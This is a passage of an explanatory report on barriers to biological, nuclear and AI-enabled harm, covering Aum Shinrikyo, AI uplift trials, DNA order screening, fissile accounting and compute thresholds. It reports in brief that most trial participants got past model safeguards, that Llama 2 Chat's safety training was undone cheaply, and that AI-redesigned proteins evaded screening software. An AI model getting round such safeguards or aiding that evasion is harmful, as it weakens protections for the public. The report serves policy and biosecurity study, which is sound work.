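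Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from interviews with people who worked in the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s with leading virologists from a nearby university. The virologists spent about five years learning to do weapons work, even with teachers from an older weapons facility. The American programme began with no such teachers, and its veterans told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. Living organisms vary with handling and surroundings, and experience with one helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches to a different agent starts again almost from nothing.

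A former Soviet scientist at first told Ouagrham-Gormley that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon. She asked him to go through the whole process from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know, until he decided that one person could not have all the expertise and that it wasn't so simple. A project that needs a team also needs management. Ouagrham-Gormley finds that the organisation of work, leadership and social environment can speed up a programme or ruin it, and that secrecy makes all of this harder because it restricts who may learn from whom.

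Judging by these programmes may overstate the difficulty for a terrorist. Armies wanted weapons they could store for years and use predictably, and they worked with the methods of their time. Twenty years of American effort is good evidence of how long it takes to build a military arsenal from scratch, but weaker evidence of how long someone today would need for something much less ambitious.

### Aum Shinrikyo

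The best evidence about non-state groups comes from the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any such group. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Bleek worked on the early stages of that research and draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

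Few terrorist groups have had more resources than the cult. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and it had bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

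In 1990, after a humiliating defeat in parliamentary elections, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered his followers to produce botulinum toxin, a poison made by bacteria. They made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid. It had no effect on mice, but they sprayed it from trucks anyway, near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the parliament building. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. From 1992 the cult tried anthrax and spread tonnes of material in Tokyo, again apparently without harming anyone. Neighbours complained about the smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after 1995. Another attempt with the toxin failed in 1993. The cult then relied on chemical weapons, which did work, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent.

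The cult most likely failed because it never had a harmful strain of either bacterium. Bleek thinks it would probably have failed even with one, because it was also bad at the later stages. The head of the programme had no practical experience with bacteria. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of the research (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

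Secrecy and bad management held the cult back at least as much. It avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because they could have traced an attack back to it. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the others expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. Asahara started and stopped projects on a whim, and the group began mass production without checking that its product was dangerous. It had also killed a member who wanted to leave, which probably discouraged others from reporting bad news.

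Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek, however, argues that Aum's failures had as much to do with its own bungling as with the difficulty of the task, that it kept trying after each failure, and that a more competent group might not repeat its mistakes. Aum is also a single, very odd case, but it does show that money, science degrees and strong motivation are not enough by themselves, and that ordinary police work can set back a programme the police haven't discovered.

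### Does AI supply the missing skill?

Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can try to diagnose a failed experiment, which makes it more like an experienced colleague than earlier written sources were. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more people can do with AI than without it. They have measured it both in tests of knowledge and planning and in the laboratory, with very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based problems. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; accuracy more than tripled. On a test of practical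 virology problems, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it. Experts without AI scored 22 per cent, although they had at most half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The written test results come from only ten people, none with a scientific background, who answered many questions. On one long virology task, AI made no clear difference, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key research paper. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks was in finding the right information.

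Anthropic's own trial, which tested how well people could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, also found a large effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison of such trials, reports scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. It also lists two small laboratory trials from 2025. One, by Anthropic, had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten and found an inconclusive trend in favour of AI.

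*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The tasks were basic pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, they represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

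The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: the cells, the DNA and the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), and they got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

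AI may still have made a difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people in either group finished that the data are consistent with AI even doubling the completion rate. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attempt would be, because the laboratory was already built and stocked, the organisers had simplified some tasks, and participants did not have to hide their work.

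A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that a lack of practical skill explains fewer of the failures on the DNA task than the original coding implied. Only 12 people with AI had completed the task, although 56 were coded as having asked for the right materials. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 went into their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. Choosing the pieces needs no manual skill, and the models frequently gave bad advice about it. Still, 17 of the 29 failed even with a workable plan, and those who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with.

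Models have improved since then. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Models are also getting better at reading messy experimental results, a skill that scientists usually learn through lab work. In OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol across 100 routine tasks of this kind, though OpenAI notes that models still have some shortcomings.

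None of these newer results measures what a novice can do in a laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how much two recent models help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, but the trial was small and involved no laboratory work. Reflection, which developed Beam, is at an early stage of laboratory trials. The hands-on result from 2025 is a poor guide to the models people use now, particularly because some of the failures behind it came from errors that later models avoid.

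### Is the barrier lasting or eroding?

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Basic manual techniques can be learned in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer living organisms. The 2025 trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the organisers had expected, but very few completed the whole sequence.

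Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the barrier will last because new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create, according to George Mason University's summary of an interview with her (2024). Working scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) described limits to using AI for physical work. One laboratory considered using AI to automate the placing of fragile tissue samples under a microscope and decided that a person would do it more reliably. Another scientist said that AI could help plan pieces of an experiment but could not connect the stations in the laboratory. These scientists know the work, but they are giving opinions about current tools and have a stake in the value of their own experience.

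Much of this disagreement is about which skills an attacker would need. Better written advice is less likely to be enough if the dangerous route requires expert judgement about unfamiliar failures than if it requires only patience and a documented procedure. Organisation is a separate barrier. An AI model would not have made Asahara less capricious. But if it gave one person the range of expertise that used to require a team, that person could work without having to manage colleagues or worry that one of them might talk to the police.

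### Overseeing people or overseeing providers

While skill remains the barrier, it makes sense to intervene where people acquire and use it. Basic training is too common to restrict, but institutions can vet people before teaching them to handle dangerous pathogens, and supervisors can notice work that has no good explanation. Governments can also give former weapons scientists reasons not to sell their experience. Aum tried to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers in 1994 and failed.

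Safeguards on AI assistance take the same approach by limiting who can get expert advice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The safeguards of that period were weak. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Unintended wrong advice did mislead many people in the 2025 laboratory trial. But giving wrong answers deliberately would also mislead honest students and researchers whenever a model misclassified them, and no such safeguard is secure on an open-weight model,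 because users can alter the model.

With automation, the user no longer needs the skill. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) describes a laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks where robots have replaced the benches. AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. If laboratories like these sell their services widely, a customer could order work without knowing how to do it, and vetting everyone with practical skill would miss that customer. The provider would have to check who is ordering and what the work is for, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers. A government can supervise a few such providers far more easily than hundreds of thousands of biologists, provided that a buyer can't split a suspicious project into harmless-looking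 orders placed with several of them.

That shift is far from complete. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and stepped in when equipment failed, and that its demonstrations involved no living cells or animals. Turner also distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity, since an experiment can run without accident and still be one that nobody should carry out. For now, skilled staff at such a laboratory could notice a suspicious order. Providers will need to build another check into the system before they automate the last of the staff's jobs.

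## Controlling scarce inputs: fissile material, DNA synthesis and computing power

A laboratory that runs experiments to order can turn a customer away, because the customer needs something that only the laboratory has. Governments use the same leverage over materials and equipment. Rather than judge the intentions of everyone who might want a weapon, they watch one input that every weapon-maker has to obtain. Six features make an input a good control point:

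- It is necessary, so nobody can do the harm without it.
- It is hard to replace with something cheaper or more common.
- It is detectable, because making or using it leaves signs that outsiders can find.
- It is countable, so an inspector can say how much of it someone has.
- It is deniable, meaning that whoever holds it can keep it from others.
- Few suppliers make it.

Withholding an input would stop people only if the input is necessary and hard to replace. Its other features determine whether anyone can withhold it. In the "easy nukes" story, glass is necessary and hard to replace, but nobody could withhold it because every house already has some.

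Most of this list comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts physical inputs with ideas. Anyone can copy an algorithm at almost no cost, and one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A computer chip is easier to control because it can't do two people's work at once and its owner can cut off access by unplugging it.

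| Test | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | Compute for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, for any nuclear weapon | Only for some routes to a pathogen | Yes for training leading models, much less for running released ones |
| Hard to replace | Yes | Partly | Partly, since better algorithms reduce the need for it |
| Detectable | Large plants are, small ones much less so | Poorly | Large data centres are |
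| Countable | Yes, in kilograms | The sequence matters, not the amount | Yes, in chips or operations |
| Deniable | Yes | Yes, while customers order from companies | Yes for chips, no for released models |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | Yes, for advanced chips |

### Accounting for fissile material

Uranium is a fairly common metal, but nobody can make a bomb from natural uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so most enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in mass, over many stages. The alternative is plutonium, which barely exists in nature. Reactors produce it from uranium-238, but it remains mixed with highly radioactive waste until someone extracts it chemically,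 a step called reprocessing. Anyone who wants a bomb therefore needs the product of an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and both kinds of plant also have civilian uses.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, keeps accounts of fissile material. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a weapon, if the state had prepared everything else in advance.

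| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a compound |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Inspectors at each facility aim to confirm that no significant quantity has gone missing over the accounting period, including through many small thefts, and that nobody has removed one all at once. The conversion times determine how often they need to inspect. They must check separated plutonium frequently because a state could use it within days, but they can check low-enriched uranium less often.

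Inspectors check for missing material by taking the opening stock, adding what arrived or was produced, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with a measurement of what remains. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is never exactly zero at a plant that handles powders and liquids, because no measurement is perfect. If a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and its books are accurate to within 1 per cent, the error could be as large as 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. This is one reason the agency also relies on seals, cameras and checks that a plant's layout matches its declared design.

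A bomb can require less material than the IAEA's significant quantity, which people often mistake for the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA also adopted 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its member states treat any change as a political question. Moore thinks the higher figure arguably leaves a gap in the system, since a state might divert enough for a weapon without reaching the threshold.

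A bigger gap concerns material that states never declare. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 137 had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137. In another 61, it could confirm this only for declared material.

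### What cheaper enrichment does to the regime

Undeclared plants were less of a worry when uranium enrichment required an enormous factory. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, who writes that early American enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast, had removed the need for such a large factory. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that fitted into a school cafeteria, ran on a single diesel generator and produced enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

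*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Fourteen of them acquired centrifuges with small teams and modest technical resources that many developing countries could now match, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp argues that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover. He also found that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped the past programmes, according to MIT News. Because hidden centrifuge plants are also extremely hard to detect, Kemp suggests that policy may have to concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons.

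On this account, a bomb still needs as much fissile material as before, but cheaper enrichment weakens the regime because a small plant is hard to detect and its builders don't depend on a few foreign suppliers who could refuse them. The IAEA's records can be completely accurate while a state enriches uranium at a site the agency doesn't know about.

The main evidence against alarm is that so few states have built the bomb in the half century since the technology became this accessible, though many more could have. If technical barriers don't explain their restraint, alliances, treaties and a lack of interest probably do, which supports Kemp's advice about motives. Scarcity would then do less to explain why there are so few nuclear states than the comparison with easy nukes suggests. Technical barriers matter more for private groups. Aum Shinrikyo might have found $20 million, but it had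 trouble growing bacteria, and a bomb would also have required a supply of uranium, competent engineers and years of undisturbed work.

Lasers, which can separate isotopes by exciting one and not the other, could lower the cost of enrichment further. When GE Hitachi planned a commercial laser enrichment plant, it stood to profit considerably if the method proved cheaper than centrifuges. Consumers had much less to gain, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, because enrichment typically makes up no more than 5 per cent of the cost of electricity. The danger that the technology would spread was potentially significant but very hard to estimate. A regulator in this position has to weigh private profits against a much less certain public risk, and withdrawing the licence will not help once another country has copied the method.

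### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it. They send a company the sequence of chemical letters they want, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. The company can check both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms and genes for toxins, and a specialist examines the order if there is a match. Staff also check that the buyer is who they claim to be, works at a real institution and has a plausible use for the material. Both checks are needed because a legitimate customer, such as a vaccine laboratory, can have good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus.

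An IAEA inspector can treat any 8 kilograms of plutonium alike, but the quantity of DNA is almost useless for judging its danger, because a harmful sequence weighs practically the same as a harmless one of the same length. Someone who knows what to look for has to examine every order. A person can also obtain a pathogen from a laboratory or from nature, without using synthetic DNA.

Screening DNA orders works only while buyers depend on companies to make the DNA. Benchtop synthesis machines would let their owners skip the check, unless the manufacturer built one in. Bostrom therefore suggests restricting who can buy these machines and having a few closely monitored providers offer synthesis as a service. He presents this as a partial protection against a limited set of dangers. Researchers would lose some speed and privacy, and the remaining providers would gain a great deal of market power.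 The arrangement would also need broad international support, since a provider in a country with no rules could ship to customers anywhere.

A DNA synthesis provider that screens orders carefully can still miss a dangerous sequence if it is new. Screening software looks mainly for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but AI protein design tools can propose a very different sequence for a protein with a similar shape, and perhaps the same function. The 2025 *Science* paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues in a team led from Microsoft, tested this by using such tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern. Many of the new versions escaped existing screening software.

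Before publishing, the team told the makers of the screening tools about the problem, as security researchers do with software flaws, and the makers developed repairs. The updated tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions that computer models rated most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful, and most may well work worse than the originals. Still, some of the likeliest versions got through, and better design tools will produce new gaps. Checks on the customer don't have this weakness because they don't depend on recognising the sequence.

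Laws on screening DNA orders were still unfinished at the start of 2026. American rules worked through research funding, and a 2024 framework told scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory if the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. Britain had voluntary guidance. Many of the largest companies screen anyway, which protects against careless buyers, but a determined buyer can look for a company that doesn't, and that company may well charge less because it saves the cost of checking.

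### The case for controlling compute

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply, and rate none of the other inputs high on any of these. Large AI data centres can cover several football fields, use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes and need planning permission. Their owners can exclude a user by cutting off access. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

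Governments can monitor computing power to see who is building what, direct it towards some projects and away from others, or cut it off to stop a project. The paper's proposals include reporting rules for cloud companies, a registry of chips and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. Its many contributors disagree about which are desirable. They warn that such controls could expose private and commercial information and concentrate power in whoever runs them. They also want governments to exempt consumer devices.

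Most existing rules rely on a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetical operations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

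The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra duties to test it and manage its risks. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a higher reporting threshold of 10^26. It also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since specialised models can be powerful with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

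These numbers are useful because a developer can estimate them before training begins and because reaching large ones requires large facilities. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip in 2024, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 of them. At the power consumption Sastry and colleagues give, the chips' servers alone would draw about 41 megawatts. The threshold only identifies models that deserve a closer look and doesn't measure danger, so a model above it may be harmless.

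Export controls use the same bottleneck against rival states. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia. Chips are harder to detect at a border than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Still, China remains more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the computing capacity of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A single site can't show how much of China's disadvantage comes from the controls. The controls also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to build their own supply chain, and if they succeed, the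 United States will lose much of its leverage.

### Five ways around a compute threshold

Kembery groups the developments that weaken compute controls into five pathways: small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and open-weight models. The pathways reinforce one another, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a range from 5.3 to 13 months. At the central rate, a capability that today takes ten times the compute threshold would fall below it in about 28 months, or between 18 and 43 months across the full range. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission also designate models below the threshold, but someone first has to notice them.

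Sastry and colleagues accept this trend but argue that the most capable models will keep needing more compute, because companies use each gain in efficiency to build better models. A compute threshold can therefore continue to cover the most capable models if regulators review it at least once a year. Focusing on those models makes sense if the danger comes from having the most capable model in the world, but less so if it comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, because a model that reaches that level is dangerous even when better ones exist.

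**Hidden models.** A model can escape oversight because its training compute falls below the threshold, because its developer fails to report it properly, or because it is in another country. Large companies can also release models quietly, as OpenAI did in 2024, when GPT-4o briefly led a public ranking of chatbots under the name "gpt2" before its identity became known. Chip smuggling makes oversight harder, since a regulator who doesn't know where the chips are can't ask their owners what they are training. Satellite images can show most data centres, but not which programs they run.

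**Augmented models.** People can make a finished model more capable, for instance with better prompts, extra training on a narrow task or software that lets it use tools. Kembery cites a 2023 analysis in which some of these techniques improved models as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would, at less than 1 per cent of the cost. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform some tasks as well as one trained with up to 2 × 10^26, twice the old American threshold. Bengio and colleagues found that by February 2026 improvements came increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A rule that counts only training operations misses that extra computation.

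Augmentation can also remove safeguards. Although Meta had invested in safety testing, researchers with $200 and a single graphics chip undid the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights the company had released.

**Decentralised training.** If developers could split training among many small sites, they would not need a conspicuous data centre. This was the least developed pathway in 2024. Akash, a marketplace where people rent out spare computing power, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips at the time. At about 1.25 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, they would together take around 300 years to reach 10^26 operations. However, even this tiny network could reach 10^23, the lower American threshold for specialised models, in less than four months. Research on training with less communication between sites could make larger projects practical, but Sastry and colleagues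 expect these would still need enormous resources.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it and needs only enough hardware to run it, which is far less than training requires. The analogy with uranium fails here, because a stolen bomb design still leaves the thief without fissile material, whereas released weights are the finished product of all the compute used in training. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. China's AI developers, whom American regulators can't instruct, release many of their models with open weights.

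Benchmarks may make small models look better than they are, since their developers can train for the tests. But even a two-year lag would give a government little time to pass a law. Developers can withdraw access to a closed service after discovering a problem, but they can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

A ban on open weights would sacrifice real advantages. Outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect, small companies can adapt it cheaply, and users can keep their data on their own machines. Supporters also say that open release democratises AI. Kembery objects that democracy means making decisions together, not distributing tools widely, and that a democratic public might well vote to restrict a dangerous tool. Kembery favours graded access, in which a researcher might inspect or adapt parts of a model without receiving a copy, and argues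 that policymakers can set the level of access sensibly only if they know how much it would help both honest and malicious users. Graded access works only for models whose weights nobody has yet released.

### How long does a high price keep people out?

The cost of running AI also limits what people can do with it, and that cost is falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

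Suppose that some harmful project needs AI work that costs $1 million today, and that a government counts on the price to keep it from anyone with less than $10,000 to spend. If the cost is C, the budget is B and the cost falls by a factor r each year, the protection lasts

t = ln(C / B) / ln(r)

years. With C / B = 100 and r = 13, that is 4.61 / 2.56, or about 1.8 years. The time grows only with the logarithm of the gap, so making the project ten times as expensive at the start would add less than eleven months.

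The decline slows over time, however. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows smoothly between those rates, the hundredfold drop takes about 16 months instead of 21. The estimate in the full study, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, covers only the period since 2023, and nobody knows how long the trend will last.

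Other methods give very different results. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted price index from more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. The table shows how long the protection would last at each rate.

| Fall in cost needed | 13-fold a year | 4.7-fold a year | 2.1-fold a year (Zhu) |
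|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 1.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 100-fold | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | 9.5 years |

Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens for each task, which cancels out the lower price per token. If that continued, the barrier would never fall. Earlier estimates varied just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and another that found declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a second.

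The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An average buyer who always wants the latest model may pay as much as before, while someone who needs one fixed ability can wait and buy the cheapest model that has it. The estimate by Roodman and Bye is therefore more relevant to misuse. But the cost of finishing a long project may fall more slowly than the cost of answering an exam question correctly. None of these figures measures the cost of training, so the 13-fold rate is the wrong basis for adjusting a threshold that counts training operations.

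### When the input stops being scarce

The IAEA still bases its inspection goals on values it published in 1980. It can do so because physics determines how much fissile material a chain reaction needs, and better engineering can reduce that amount only so far. Enrichment has become cheaper, but a weapon still requires kilograms of material. With compute, both the price of an operation and the number of operations needed for a given result fall, so a threshold that was sensible in 2023 can become obsolete within a few years. DNA screening becomes outdated for a different reason, as people learn to design sequences that the databases don't contain.

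Input controls therefore mostly delay dangerous uses of a technology, and the length of the delay depends on how fast efficiency improves. Sastry and colleagues make the same point about compute, and want society to use the delay to build defences. A regulator can lower the threshold for control as the technology improves, but each reduction brings in more people with ordinary reasons for using the input. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies to a few companies. One low enough to cover everything a specialised model might do would also apply to universities, hospitals and small firms, and the cost of checking users would rise as the share of dangerous ones fell.

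In the easy nukes story, glass and batteries are too common to control from the start. Computing power might gradually become too common to control as well. Kembery describes a case in which dangerous capabilities need no more computing power than a smartphone has, so a regulator would have to oversee almost every device in the world. Stopping new sales would not help much by then, because people would keep their phones and the models they had already downloaded.

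## Whether more capability helps attackers or defenders

When an input such as computing power becomes too common to control, both attackers and defenders get it. An AI model that helps a thief find a flaw in a bank's software can also help the bank find and repair it. Whether people end up safer depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how effective investment in attack is relative to investment in defence in a given kind of conflict.

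The balance between offence and defence depends on which actors are involved and what the attacker is trying to do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, note that most claims about how the balance has changed through history are about European states trying to seize one another's territory. Nuclear missiles arguably made it harder to conquer a great power but much easier to destroy its cities, so whether they favour attack or defence depends on the attacker's objective.

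In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy made the more general complaint that the concept of an offense-defense balance was too vague and too broad to be useful in theory. Scholars had defined the balance by how easily an army can take territory, the kinds of weapons it has, the resources an attacker needs and the incentive to strike first. A hypothesis about war that is plausible under one of these definitions can be wrong under another. Garfinkel and Dafoe avoid part of the problem by leaving out first-strike advantage, which most later scholars treat separately, and by expressing the rest as a function.

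### A balance that moves as both sides invest

Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests and S some measure of how well the attack goes. The function F gives the success an attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Anyone who uses it has to say what counts as success and whether investment is measured in dollars, soldiers or something else. This doesn't fully answer Levy, since two analysts can choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions, but a reader can see why they disagree.

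Older definitions usually reduced the balance to one number. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. That assumes $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, which need not be true. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore let the ratio depend on how much the defender has invested:

R(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

S* is the level of success the attacker wants. A higher R means an easier attack, and R can change as D grows even if nobody invents anything.

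Their model of a ground invasion shows how. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of attacking troops, and every defending unit cancels two attacking ones. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one crossing, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, 0.8 gets through. With five each, nobody does, because every crossing now has half a unit of defenders, which is enough to cancel the one unit of attackers that fits.

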